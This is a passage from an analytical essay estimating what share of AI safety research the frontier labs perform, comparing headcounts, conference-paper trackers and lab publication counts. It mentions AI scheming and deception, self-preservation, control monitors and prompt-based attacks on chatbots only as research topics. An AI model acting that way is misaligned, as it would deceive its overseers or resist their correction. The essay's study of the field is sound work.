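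The number of researchers outside the labs is uncertain too. McAleese's 2022 table missed older organisations that had 143 FTEs in 2025, and the 2025 table dropped the "Other" row, which had included 80 independent researchers and students. The next table shows how correcting for these omissions changes the lab share, using McAleese's lab counts of 55 and 90.

| Treatment of researchers outside the labs | Lab share 2022 | Lab share 2025 | Break-even for 2025 |
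|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 20% | 15% | 127 |
| "Other" left out of 2022 | 28% | 15% | 199 |
| Overlooked organisations added to 2022, "Other" left out | 16% | 15% | 99 |
| Overlooked organisations added to 2022, "Other" kept at 80 in both years | 13% | 13% | 90 |

In the last row, the lab share doesn't change. The published fall from 20% to 15% could therefore come from McAleese's wider search in 2025, which found many more employers outside the labs but only one more lab. However, the last two rows assume that the overlooked organisations were as large in 2022 as in 2025. If they were half that size, the break-even point in the last row rises from 90 to 111.

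### Google DeepMind's 30 to 50

The best figure for any lab's safety team comes from Google DeepMind. In August 2024, it told a reader that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible for the size of its AGI alignment and frontier safety teams, depending on where one drew the boundary. The range excluded people working on present-day safety, such as the Gemini Safety team, and on adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them.

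McAleese's estimate of 30 for September 2025 is the low end of a range that was already a year old. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought the team had more than 40 people. Using 50 instead of 30 would raise the labs' total to 110 and their share to 18%. That is still below the published 20% for 2022, but if the 2022 count is also corrected to include the overlooked organisations at full size, the share would have risen.

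The 2024 range of 30 to 50 people also helps to check the 2022 figure. The team nearly doubled between the start of 2023 and August 2024, so it would have had about 16 to 26 people when that growth began. McAleese's estimate of 20 for late 2022 is close to the middle of that range. The upper bound of 60 looks much too high, at least if the definition excludes present-day safety.

That boundary has since moved. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that their team used to avoid Gemini's day-to-day priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. The team now works on some of them because it thinks today's models are probably similar to the ones that will speed up AI research. It looks for projects likely to carry over to future systems and works with the Gemini teams to add the results to the product. A 2024 count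 that left out all work on current products would, if repeated in 2026, leave out some of this team's projects.

### The 200 people at OpenAI

The highest published figure for a single lab comes from the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman over the future of OpenAI. Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's safety and security committee, testified about its safety teams. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, an entry by Hayden Field in The Verge's live coverage, lists the teams he described:

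- Safety systems works on guardrails and evaluations.
- Preparedness deals with the company's framework for severe risks.
- Alignment helps train models to follow human values.
- Model policy writes the Model Spec, the document describing how OpenAI wants its models to behave.
- Other teams carry out investigations.

McAleese listed 15 technical safety FTEs at OpenAI in 2025, less than a tenth of Kolter's figure. Hiring may explain part of the difference, but much of it must come from differing definitions of safety work. McAleese's criteria cover the alignment team and probably some of the people who test models for dangerous abilities. They probably exclude people who investigate accounts used for fraud or decide how a chatbot should respond to medical questions.

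Kolter's figure of 200 may also leave out some researchers. He said other teams had taken over some of the research once done by the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, and those other teams may not all be on his list.

Kolter was in a good position to know, but he was testifying in a case where OpenAI had reason to define safety broadly. Musk's lawyer suggested that Altman had stolen from a charity, according to Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge. A large safety staff would help OpenAI argue that it still took its original purpose seriously. Lopatto and Field also report testimony from Joshua Achiam, who joined OpenAI as a safety researcher in 2017 and had since become "chief futurist", studying AI's effects on society, the economy and security. A broad definition of safety work could include that job, though McAleese's technical table would not.

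Replacing McAleese's 15 with 200 would raise the labs' total to 275 and their share to

275 / (275 + 514) ≈ 35%.

That change alone would turn a fall of five percentage points into a rise of fifteen. It would also count guardrail and policy staff at one lab but not at any other employer.

### Anthropic and Olson's total

Anthropic affects the 2025 result most because McAleese estimates that it has more researchers than any other lab. Its total staff limits how many it could have had in 2022. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023. McAleese's upper bound of 40 technical safety researchers for late 2022 would be nearly half of that number, and the central estimate of 15 would be 18%.

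Nearly half is possible for a company founded by people worried about AI safety, but a share that high makes 150, the top of the labs' combined range, less likely. Reaching it would require 40 people at Anthropic, 50 at OpenAI and 60 at DeepMind. Using 16 to 26 for DeepMind and keeping McAleese's ranges for the other two gives 26 to 116 lab researchers in 2022. The break-even point for 2025 is then between 60 and 269. McAleese's figure of 90 is also within that narrower range, so the lab share could still have risen or fallen.

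Olson's count of March 2026 allows a newer but rough estimate for Anthropic. Olson calls the count "a rough estimate" and describes the jobs as "safety-oriented roles". Mentat's summary of the column puts the total of about 373 at 3.4% of the four labs' combined staff of more than 11,000. It also gives about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. If the 373 includes those numbers, about 170 people remain for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If 50 of them work at Google DeepMind, Anthropic has about 120, three times McAleese's figure.

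The figure of 120 for Anthropic includes the errors in all the other numbers. If Olson also counted Gemini Safety, Google DeepMind would have more than 50 of the 170 and Anthropic fewer than 120. Without a clear definition of safety work, it's hard to tell whether the difference from McAleese's 40 reflects hiring or broader criteria.

The number of safety researchers at Anthropic could depend heavily on which teams are counted. Anthropic lists an interpretability team, which any count of technical safety research would include. Most counts would probably also include its Frontier Red Team, which examines what the most capable models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. Societal Impacts is also a technical research team, but it studies how people use AI and works closely with the policy and safeguards teams. Including it would make sense in a count of research on the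 effects of current products, but less so in a count of research on keeping far more capable systems from causing severe harm.

Defining safety staff by their employer's purpose would include far too many people. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, states the company's public benefit purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Taken literally, that would make all of its roughly 5,300 employees safety staff, including subscription salespeople.

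### Labs missing from McAleese's table

McAleese's 2025 table has no row for xAI, but the omission has little effect on the labs' share. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Adding three people to the labs' 90 would leave their share at 15%.

Omitting other companies could matter more. The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers, including Mistral in France and three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. McAleese's technical table includes a research group at Peking University but none of these four companies. If they employ any technical safety researchers, counting them as frontier labs would raise the labs' share in 2025, though a fair comparison would also have to include any they employed in 2022. Any at Alibaba Cloud would be hard to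 count because the company splits safety work between the team that develops its Qwen models and a separate security team.

### Wide and narrow definitions

Putting Olson's 373 beside McAleese's 514 researchers outside the labs gives

373 / (373 + 514) ≈ 42%.

This calculation implies that the lab share has doubled since 2022, but it uses a wide definition of safety researcher for the labs in 2026 and a narrow one for everyone else and for the 2022 count.

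Changing the definition of a safety researcher can greatly distort measured growth. Suppose a lab has 20 alignment researchers and 60 people working on content filters and abuse monitoring in both 2022 and 2026. Counting only the alignment researchers in 2022 but both groups in 2026 would make the safety staff appear to quadruple from 20 to 80, although neither group grew.

The same problem affects researchers outside the labs. Many university researchers study how to make models resist attacks, and private companies filter harmful content for websites. McAleese's count of 514 includes some of these people, such as the staff of a few AI security startups, but leaves out many others. A count that includes present-day safety work at OpenAI should include it elsewhere too.

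The labs' share is much smaller when the whole field is counted more broadly. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks. Olson's 373 people at the labs would be 19% of 2,000 or 12% of 3,000. These percentages are rough, because 80,000 Hours includes policy work and may not count everyone in Olson's total. But a broad count of lab staff can give the labs a 42% share if the rest of the field is counted narrowly, or 12% if it is counted broadly too.

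McAleese's tables include policy and governance staff in both years, which allows a better comparison under one wider definition. The labs had 20 non-technical FTEs in each year, 10 at OpenAI and 10 at DeepMind. Counting technical and non-technical staff together, the labs had 75 of 363 FTEs in 2022 and 110 of 1,093 in 2025. Their share fell from 21% to 10%, more steeply than for technical work alone, because policy work outside the labs grew quickly.

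The governance entries also have gaps. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* objected that McAleese had included Google DeepMind but not other companies with safety or governance teams. The technical table does include Anthropic and OpenAI, but the non-technical table has no row for Anthropic, which has a policy team. Adding 10 people for Anthropic to the non-technical table would raise the labs' combined share in 2025 only from 10% to 11%.

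The wide figures probably reflect some real growth as well as a change of definition. OpenAI's 200 safety staff in 2026 are about 13 times McAleese's figure of 15 for 2025. Applying the same ratio to the 20 researchers McAleese counted in 2022 would give about 267 safety staff, which seems far too many because OpenAI probably employed only 530 or so people then. OpenAI's work on guardrails, evaluations and investigations has therefore probably grown much faster than its alignment research. People who include such work in AI safety may be right that the field moved towards the labs, but showing this would require a wide count for 2022, both at the labs and elsewhere.

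### Safety work outside the safety teams

Even with an agreed definition, counting the members of safety teams would miss some of the labs' safety work. In 2024, for example, Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how Google identifies and handles severe risks from its models. At the time, the AGI Safety and Alignment team did much of the related work itself. By July 2026, according to Shah and Farquhar, this work had spread to "a huge number of teams across Google".

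Some of these partner teams develop evaluations. One studied whether language models can manipulate people in harmful ways, and another wrote a framework for assessing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The safety team used both when it assessed the risks of Gemini 3 Pro. It has also worked with Google's security staff to build systems that monitor AI agents inside the company.

Other employees turn research into part of the product. The safety team's interpretability researchers helped build probes, which read a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Adding the probes to Gemini was complicated because they affect many parts of the system that runs the model. A list of safety team members would omit an engineer who spent a month making a probe run fast enough, even though that month was safety work.

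A lab with a safety team of 40 and another 200 engineers who each spend 15% of their time on safety could report 40 team members, 70 full-time equivalents (40 + 0.15 × 200), or 240 people who do some safety work. If it then moved researchers from the safety team to other teams to do the same work, as OpenAI says it did, only the first number would fall.

Counting part-time work could also change whether the published lab share rose or fell. If 250 engineers across the four labs in McAleese's table each spent 15% of their time on technical safety in 2025, they would add 37.5 FTEs, just enough to bring the labs from 90 to the break-even point of 127. But engineers may also have done such work in 2022. If 125 engineers spent the same share of their time on it that year, the labs' 2022 total would rise from 55 to about 74. With part-time work counted in both years, the lab share would then have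 fallen from 25% to 20%.

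## Who writes the safety papers

Research papers list their authors' employers, so counting papers avoids some of the guesswork in estimating how many safety researchers a lab has. The AI Safety Research Tracker is a public dataset of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning (ML) conferences. Its creators described it in July 2026 in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the paper into one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, under AI safety.

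| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

From 2022 to 2025 the number of safety papers grew by a factor of 15.5. Part of that growth came from the conferences themselves, which accepted 2.45 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. The rest came from safety's rising share of them:

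15.5 / 2.45 ≈ 6.3

If the share had stayed at its 2022 level, the conferences would have accepted about 118 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744. Acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30%, so the conferences did not simply become easier to get into.

McAleese's technical headcount only a little more than doubled over the same three years, so the number of papers per researcher rose from about 0.17 in 2022 to 1.2 in 2025. Either the researchers McAleese counted became seven times as productive or, as the affiliations on the papers suggest, most of the new papers came from people outside the headcount.

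*Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), a study of how safety research treats racism, found nearly the same trend in 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including these three. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Both counts used DeepSeek models and sorted papers into almost the same four classes, so they may share some errors. But Silva also ran a sample through an unrelated model. When the sample was weighted to match the full set of papers, the two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged under safety or ethics at all.

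### Leading a paper and taking part in one

To find out who was behind the safety papers, the tracker's creators searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. It also chose a primary organisation for each paper, presumably the one that led the work. The creators retrieved the full text of about 2,300 of the 2,328 papers.

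A company counts as the primary organisation only if its own staff led the paper, so one Google DeepMind co-author among several university authors is not enough. A training programme can get the credit even if it appears only in the acknowledgements. If a MATS fellow writes a paper with a mentor at Google DeepMind, the paper normally counts as MATS's by primary affiliation, but it counts for both organisations by any affiliation.

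The choice of rule changes the ranking:

| | Papers by primary affiliation | Papers by any affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 48 | at least 48 |
| Mila, a research institute in Montreal | 46 | at least 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 42 | 107 |
| OpenAI | at most 42 | 74 |
| Anthropic | at most 42 | 51 |

OpenAI and Anthropic rank below the top three by primary affiliation, so neither can have led more than 42 papers. The three labs together therefore led at most

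(42 + 42 + 42) / 2,300 ≈ 5.5%

of the safety papers. By any affiliation, their share is at most

(107 + 74 + 51) / 2,300 ≈ 10.1%.

The true figures are probably lower. OpenAI and Anthropic may have led far fewer than 42 papers each, and a paper with authors from two labs counts twice in the second sum. The lower limits are 1.8% by the first rule and 4.7% by the second, counting only Google DeepMind's papers. The tracker's creators estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations with the organisations on their list. Correcting for that would raise the upper limit for any affiliation to about 11%.

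The primary ranking is somewhat unfair to the labs. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* notes in a footnote that the language model was more lenient with organisations that aren't companies, and sometimes credited Mila with papers that its members had only co-written or mentored. Mila's total of 46 therefore includes some papers that it did not lead. Google DeepMind took part in 65 papers that it did not lead, or 61% of the safety papers with its name on them.

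Some of those 65 papers probably came from mentoring. Shah and Farquhar write that their team at Google DeepMind advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years, which is roughly one a year for each member of a team of 30 to 50. For example, the team found that one apparent case of self-preservation came from ambiguous instructions, then supervised outside researchers to help establish model forensics, the study of why a model did something suspicious. The 70 works are not a subset of the 65 papers, because advisers may not be listed as authors and many of the works may never have been submitted to one of the three conferences.

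Advising makes it harder to say where work is done, because students or fellows paid by someone else may be running experiments that a lab employee proposed and guided. If so, the share of papers a lab leads understates its influence over outside research, though people outside the lab still do the extra work.

The labs look more isolated in *What holds AI safety together?*, in which social science doctoral students mapped co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. They call the labs "surprisingly insular" and put universities at the centre of the network. A small group of people with several affiliations connects the network, and many of them switch between academia and industry mid-career. The sample is small, and the students asked readers to help check it. Their result could still be compatible with the advising at Google DeepMind if most of a lab's outside work goes through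 a few active mentors while its other staff write mainly with colleagues.

A large gap between the two rules is normal in AI research. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) sorted 33,061 AI preprints from 2024, papers posted online without waiting for peer review, by author affiliation. Among the 23,341 with known affiliations, 8% had only industry authors, but 36% had at least one industry author. Companies wrote more than three quarters of their preprints jointly with academics. Counting every paper with an industry author would therefore make companies look several times more important in almost any branch of AI.

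### Papers from outside the specialist field

Most of the growth in safety papers came from people with no visible tie to an established safety organisation. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers involved an organisation or funder on the tracker's list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. The number of papers without such a tie rose from 4 to 804, accounting for 85% of the total increase.

Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting share, but the tracker's totals allow a better estimate. About 600 papers from all years have a tie to a listed organisation or funder. Of these, 5 are from 2019 and 150 from 2026, which leaves about 445 from 2020 to 2025. The conferences accepted only 57 safety papers in 2020 and 2021, so roughly 388 to 445 of the 1,263 papers from 2022 to 2025 have such a tie. The specialist field's share of safety papers was therefore 31–35% in those four years and about half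 that in 2026.

The same calculation cannot show whether the labs' share rose or fell within those years, because the ranking of organisations combines all papers from 2019 to 2026. The ranking mostly reflects recent work, since 91% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later. If the labs had led a large share of the 215 papers from before 2024 and a small share of those since, the combined ranking would look much the same.

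A paper counts as tied to the specialist field even if its only link is a grant. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the data, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, while the next largest, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10. Most of the 804 papers in 2026 therefore seem to come from researchers with no job, fellowship or grant from the organisations usually associated with AI safety. Some may belong to university groups that McAleese counts but that are missing from the tracker's hand-compiled list. The 2026 figures also lack 45 ICML papers whose titles changed before publication. Neither gap is likely to explain the fall from a third to a sixth.

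Many of these researchers may work on safety only occasionally. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller collected safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 9,634 authors whose papers in the collection were purely about safety, only 1,233 had written more than one. The other 87% may be students who moved on, researchers who mainly study something else, or newcomers who will write more.

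Thousands of authors can amount to a few hundred full-time researchers. If each of the 8,401 authors with one paper spent three months on it, they would have contributed about 2,100 years of work, or 350 FTEs over six years. The three months are an assumption, and Roytburg and Miller define safety much more broadly than the tracker does. Still, the calculation suggests that McAleese's headcount could miss a few hundred FTEs of academic work, though probably not several thousand.

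### Why other counts give companies 1% or a third

Two other counts put the companies' share far below and far above the tracker's. The difference comes mostly from which institutions they compare.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, studied five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They selected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. To do this, they searched titles and abstracts for words such as "alignment", "privacy", "bias" and "evaluation", then had a language model check the matches. Companies account for 383 of the selected papers (33%) and universities for 795.

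They also calculated fractional authorship, which divides each paper among institutions by their number of authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets half a paper. This reduces the companies' total to 255 and the universities' to 438, and raises the companies' share to

255 / (255 + 438) ≈ 37%.

The share rises because company staff made up about two thirds of the authors on the companies' papers, while the universities' own researchers made up 55% on theirs. Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly little co-authorship between the two groups. But a paper that Google DeepMind wrote with, say, Oxford would not count as co-authorship between the groups, because Oxford isn't one of the six universities.

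The sample also treats the labs differently from the universities. OpenAlex, the database behind it, has no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues collected publications, including research blog posts, from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They did not do the same for universities, which makes the labs' share somewhat higher than if they had treated both alike. Leaving out all universities outside the sample raises the labs' share much more.

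The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks scientific publishing, has no such limit on institutions. ETO's *AI safety*, a page in its online Research Almanac, lists 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024 and says they make up 21% of the total, which must therefore be about 56,000. Google leads the companies with 363 articles, followed by Microsoft with 326. Meta has 124. OpenAI and Anthropic do not make the top ten, so neither has more than the 76 articles of the company in tenth place, Baidu. Even if both had 76, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic together would have

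(363 + 124 + 76 + 76) / 56,000 ≈ 1.1%.

According to ETO's *Documentation*, an article counts for every organisation with at least one author on it, so this share includes articles written jointly with other organisations. Some articles lack affiliation data, which could make the share slightly too low.

ETO's figures can also roughly reproduce the result that Strauss and colleagues found. Four of their six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley) are in ETO's top ten, with 1,955 articles in total. Google, Microsoft and Meta have 813. Comparing only these seven institutions gives the companies

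813 / (813 + 1,955) ≈ 29%.

The companies' share is therefore about 1% of the whole field or nearly a third of a select group, even in the same data.

| Count | Safety papers | Companies included | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker, primary affiliation | about 2,300 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | 2–5.5% |
| Tracker, any affiliation | about 2,300 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | 5–10% |
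| Strauss and colleagues, each paper counted once | 1,178 | Those three, Meta and Microsoft | 33% |
| Strauss and colleagues, fractional authorship | 693 | Those three, Meta and Microsoft | 37% |
| ETO, any affiliation | about 56,000 | Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic | about 1% |

The companies' role looks much larger when measured by citations. In generative AI as a whole, the five companies wrote 30% of the papers that Strauss and colleagues collected, by fractional authorship, but received 60% of the citations. Within safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities, even though the totals exclude OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. ETO's data show a similar pattern, with about a third of Google's safety articles among the most cited 10% for their year,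 compared with a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's.

Citations show whose work other researchers read and build on, though they are a poor measure of quality and papers about famous products attract many of them. The labs write a small part of all safety papers, but someone who says they dominate safety research has a good case if they mean the most widely discussed papers.

### Broad categories and new labels

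Each of these counts defines safety differently. *Still a drop in the bucket* calls ETO's definition "very broad", and ETO's model sometimes includes articles that do not belong. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists prominent themes that include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (corrupting the data that a model learns from). Much of this work has little to do with keeping advanced AI systems from causing severe harm.

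Safety research shows much slower growth when it is defined broadly. ETO reported that it grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, or 33% a year, while the tracker's count grew by 83% a year between 2019 and 2023. Research on fairness and data poisoning was already well established, so a count that includes it starts from a much higher base. ETO put safety at about 2% of all AI research in its analyses of both 2017–2022 and 2018–2023, whereas in the tracker, safety's share rose fivefold between 2019 and 2023.

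ETO's editions are a poor guide to change over time, though. The share of articles with American authors falls from 40% in the 2017–2022 edition to 30% and then 21% in the next two, too steep a drop to be explained by a change in who does the research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions better data on affiliations and a revised classification of research fields. Google fell from first in ETO's list of the biggest producers for 2018–2023 to seventh for 2019–2024, which may also be due to the revisions.

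Counts of safety papers differ severalfold, even at the same conferences. Silva took 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety and compared them with the categories in *Whose Safety?*. Of these papers, 27% fell under safety, 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics. Roytburg and Miller include, for example, work on uncertainty estimates and the robustness of image classifiers, which Silva leaves out.

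Sceptics can also object that researchers relabelled old subjects as safety. Someone who spent 2020 fooling image classifiers with altered pictures might have spent 2025 fooling chatbots with altered prompts. Under Silva's rules, the first project is reliability research and the second is safety research, so the researcher would have entered the safety count by switching to a newer kind of model. Alignment training, the second largest subject in the tracker with 457 papers, has a similar problem, because companies also use its methods to make chatbots more helpful.

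Few papers cover the subjects that most worry safety specialists. The tracker has 657 papers on interpretability but only 55 on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, 34 on scheming and deception, 9 on AI control and 3 on biological risks. Silva's figures imply that agent foundations, the most theoretical part of the field, grew only from about 6 papers in 2020 to 8 in 2025, while the total number of papers rose 38-fold.

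However, relabelling is unlikely to explain most of the growth. If safety had grown only as fast as the three conferences since 2022, and all 48 safety papers counted that year were correctly classified, then 626 of the 744 counted in 2025, or 84%, would have to be false positives. Interpretability is an older subject that needed no new label, yet by Silva's count it and closely related work grew from about 19 papers in 2020 to about 417 in 2025.

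Silva also had a language model reread the 3,172 papers that had passed a first screening, to remove any that mentioned safety only in passing. The model judged whether safety was one of each paper's main goals. This removed 31% of the papers, but the number remaining still rose along the same curve. This was the least reliable step in the study. An unrelated model agreed with 85% of the judgements, but much of that agreement could be chance because most papers passed. One of the researchers checked 34 disputed cases and agreed with the original model in 29.

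Another way to define the field is by motive. *TAI safety bibliographic database*, an older collection on transformative AI (TAI), included papers whose authors wanted to make such systems safe, whatever the topic. In the discussion below it, one participant warned that under this rule a paper from a known safety group can get in easily, while a similar one from an unknown university may not.

The labs' share of the tracker would be much larger if papers were selected by motive. If only the roughly 600 papers with a tie to the specialist field count as real safety research, the three labs led up to 21% of them and took part in up to 39%. People who follow that field closely mostly read those papers, which may be one reason the labs seem so prominent to them.

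### Preprints and blog posts

The tracker omits workshop papers, preprints, reports, blog posts and papers that the conferences rejected. Its creators say much of AI safety research appears in these forms, and they present their figures as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning. The omissions can be large. For example, the tracker has only 9 papers on AI control, though the topic is important to Google DeepMind's plans.

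This omission probably lowers the share of labs and specialist nonprofits more than the share of universities. Academics need conference papers for their careers, while a lab can publish on its own website and still find readers. Some lab research is never published. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that most institutions in their sample published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind.

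The missing work would have to be very one-sided to give the labs most of the field. Suppose that it all came from the three labs and that universities and nonprofits had published nothing outside the conferences. To reach 15% of the total, the labs' share of McAleese's 2025 headcount, they would need 133 more works:

(232 + 133) / (2,300 + 133) ≈ 15%

That many is easy to believe, but the labs would need more than 1,800 to reach half. Using a broader definition, Strauss and colleagues found 383 safety papers and blog posts from five companies in a little over five years. Adding all 383 to the labs' total would give the labs 23%, without removing papers already in the tracker or adding other groups' missing work. That figure leaves out website posts since March 2025 and anything the labs did not publish.

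## What lab publications show and leave out

Labs publish much of their safety research on their own websites, so counts of conference papers miss it. Several people have therefore counted what the labs themselves release. These counts cover more of the labs' work but still depend on what each company chooses to publish and what it calls a paper.

### The 80 papers of 2022 to 2024

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) seems to be the first systematic count of safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, though earlier studies had sorted AI research by subject. It includes 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024. Each paper had to appear on a company's website or have a first author who listed the company as an affiliation. It also had to concern developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse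 or accidents. That rule excluded work on fixing models already in use, technical tools for governance, and the use of AI to strengthen society's defences, such as cybersecurity.

Delaney and colleagues went through the three websites by hand and wrote a program to search an online archive of preprints for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the labs. They put each paper under the subject that fitted it best. Human feedback, which uses people's judgements to train models, had 31 papers, interpretability 19, robustness 10 and safety evaluations 9. The remaining 11 covered five smaller subjects. No paper fell under AI control or the risks of AI systems interacting with each other.

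The largest category is also the most debatable. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, complained that it included practically any paper on the later stages of training that mentioned aligning something. Excluding this category would leave 49 papers.

The study treats the 31 months as one period, so it doesn't show whether output rose or fell. A chart divides the subjects by company, but the text gives only one company figure, which is that Anthropic wrote 12 of 17 interpretability papers. The heading of the same passage counts 19 such papers, so the 17 may be left over from an earlier draft. On average, the three labs together published

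80 × 12 / 31 ≈ 31

safety papers a year. With the 55 to 90 technical safety researchers that McAleese's counts give the labs, that is one paper per researcher every two or three years. Most papers have several authors, so the rate doesn't mean that lab researchers rarely publish. But a total this small can change a lot when one company alters its policy or when a search goes wrong.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a summary page from IAPS, the think tank that published the study, gives a total of 61 papers. Faulty code had excluded some relevant preprints from the search, and the version corrected in September 2024 has 80 papers, an increase of 31%. The 19 additional papers come from the code fix, so the difference between the two totals is not evidence of growth in safety research.

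### What the search missed at Google DeepMind

The corrected version still had gaps. Stein-Perlman (2024, *IAPS*) shared the study on the forum LessWrong, where Conmy checked the program's list against the one area he knew well. He found that the list had missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability output from those months. He named three missing papers, two blog posts he considered as substantial as some Anthropic updates on the list, and two more papers that would qualify if interpretability were defined as loosely as human feedback was.

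Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had none of the search terms in their titles and no link on the company's website. He declined to add them because correcting only one company's list would make the comparison inconsistent. The study had counted Anthropic's "Circuits Updates" blog posts because Anthropic called them papers on its website, and Delaney preferred to let each company decide what a paper was.

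That choice favours companies that use the word freely. If Anthropic wrote 12 of the 19 interpretability papers, its share was 63%. Adding the three papers Conmy named would reduce it to 55%, and adding all seven items would bring it to 46%. Someone who knew Anthropic's or OpenAI's work equally well might have found omissions there too.

The finding that half was missing applies only to interpretability. Papers in that area often have titles about neurons or circuits and may not mention safety, so the search probably did better on alignment. But it did badly on interactions between AI systems. Delaney and colleagues counted no papers on that subject, but they acknowledge that Google DeepMind had published relevant work, including a set of tests for cooperation called Melting Pot.

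The errors also reached later research. Strauss and colleagues, who found that companies wrote about a third of the safety papers in their sample, used Delaney's lists to fill in publications by Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two studies are not fully independent for those two labs. Google DeepMind's papers came from another database.

A reader on LessWrong took the small number of lab papers as strong evidence that most safety research happens elsewhere. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought that outside research was competitive with the labs' and had probably done more for safety, but he didn't think counting papers was a good way to compare them. Stein-Perlman also called such counts crude because they ignore quality. He later compiled a narrower collection, *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, and planned to have safety researchers score each paper. He gave up, largely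 because he expected to struggle to find scorers.

### Anthropic's apparent decline

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) measured the share of each lab's published output that concerns safety. The sample was 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, all published by the end of 2025. These totals cover research of every kind. OpenAI's posts go back to 2016, Anthropic's to 2021 and Google DeepMind's index only to 2023.

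Finke used a Gemini model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. OpenAI's share rose, Google DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly, and Anthropic's fell steadily. Finke concluded that Anthropic owed its reputation as the safety company mostly to its work around 2023.

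Finke also offered a more innocent explanation, that the people building products such as Claude Code had started posting more. If a lab publishes 10 safety posts every year while its other posts increase from 5 to 20, safety's share of its posts falls from 67% to 33%.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* missed many of Anthropic's safety posts because Anthropic publishes them only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program had not visited. A commenter on the LessWrong copy pointed this out and had Claude list 14 examples, including studies of how to detect lies and of whether reasoning models use their written reasoning as people do. Finke agreed that the analysis needed a second version.

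Leaving out the same proportion of safety posts every year would lower Anthropic's share but wouldn't make it fall so steadily. For that, the omission has to grow, and it probably did, since several of the missing posts deal with recent subjects such as reasoning models. Suppose that Anthropic's main site had 30 posts in 2025 and 12 of them were about safety, a share of 40%. If all 14 missing posts also dated from that year, the true share would be

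(12 + 14) / (30 + 14) ≈ 59%.

Without the dates and labels of all the missing posts, nobody can tell whether including them would eliminate the decline or only make it gentler. The numbers are also small. Anthropic's 86 posts average 17 a year, so if Gemini misjudged five posts from their titles in one year, that year's share could change by almost 30 percentage points.

Finke considered the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index a much better attempt at the same comparison. In the December 2025 edition, the institute gave Anthropic the best score in every domain and credited it with "substantial investment in technical safety research". It ranked Anthropic first again in the summer of 2026. These grades are evidence against a collapse of safety research at Anthropic, but they can't rule out a modest fall in safety's share of the company's research, because the institute grades a company's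 practices as a whole and doesn't measure how it divides its research.

### Capabilities research that labs keep to themselves

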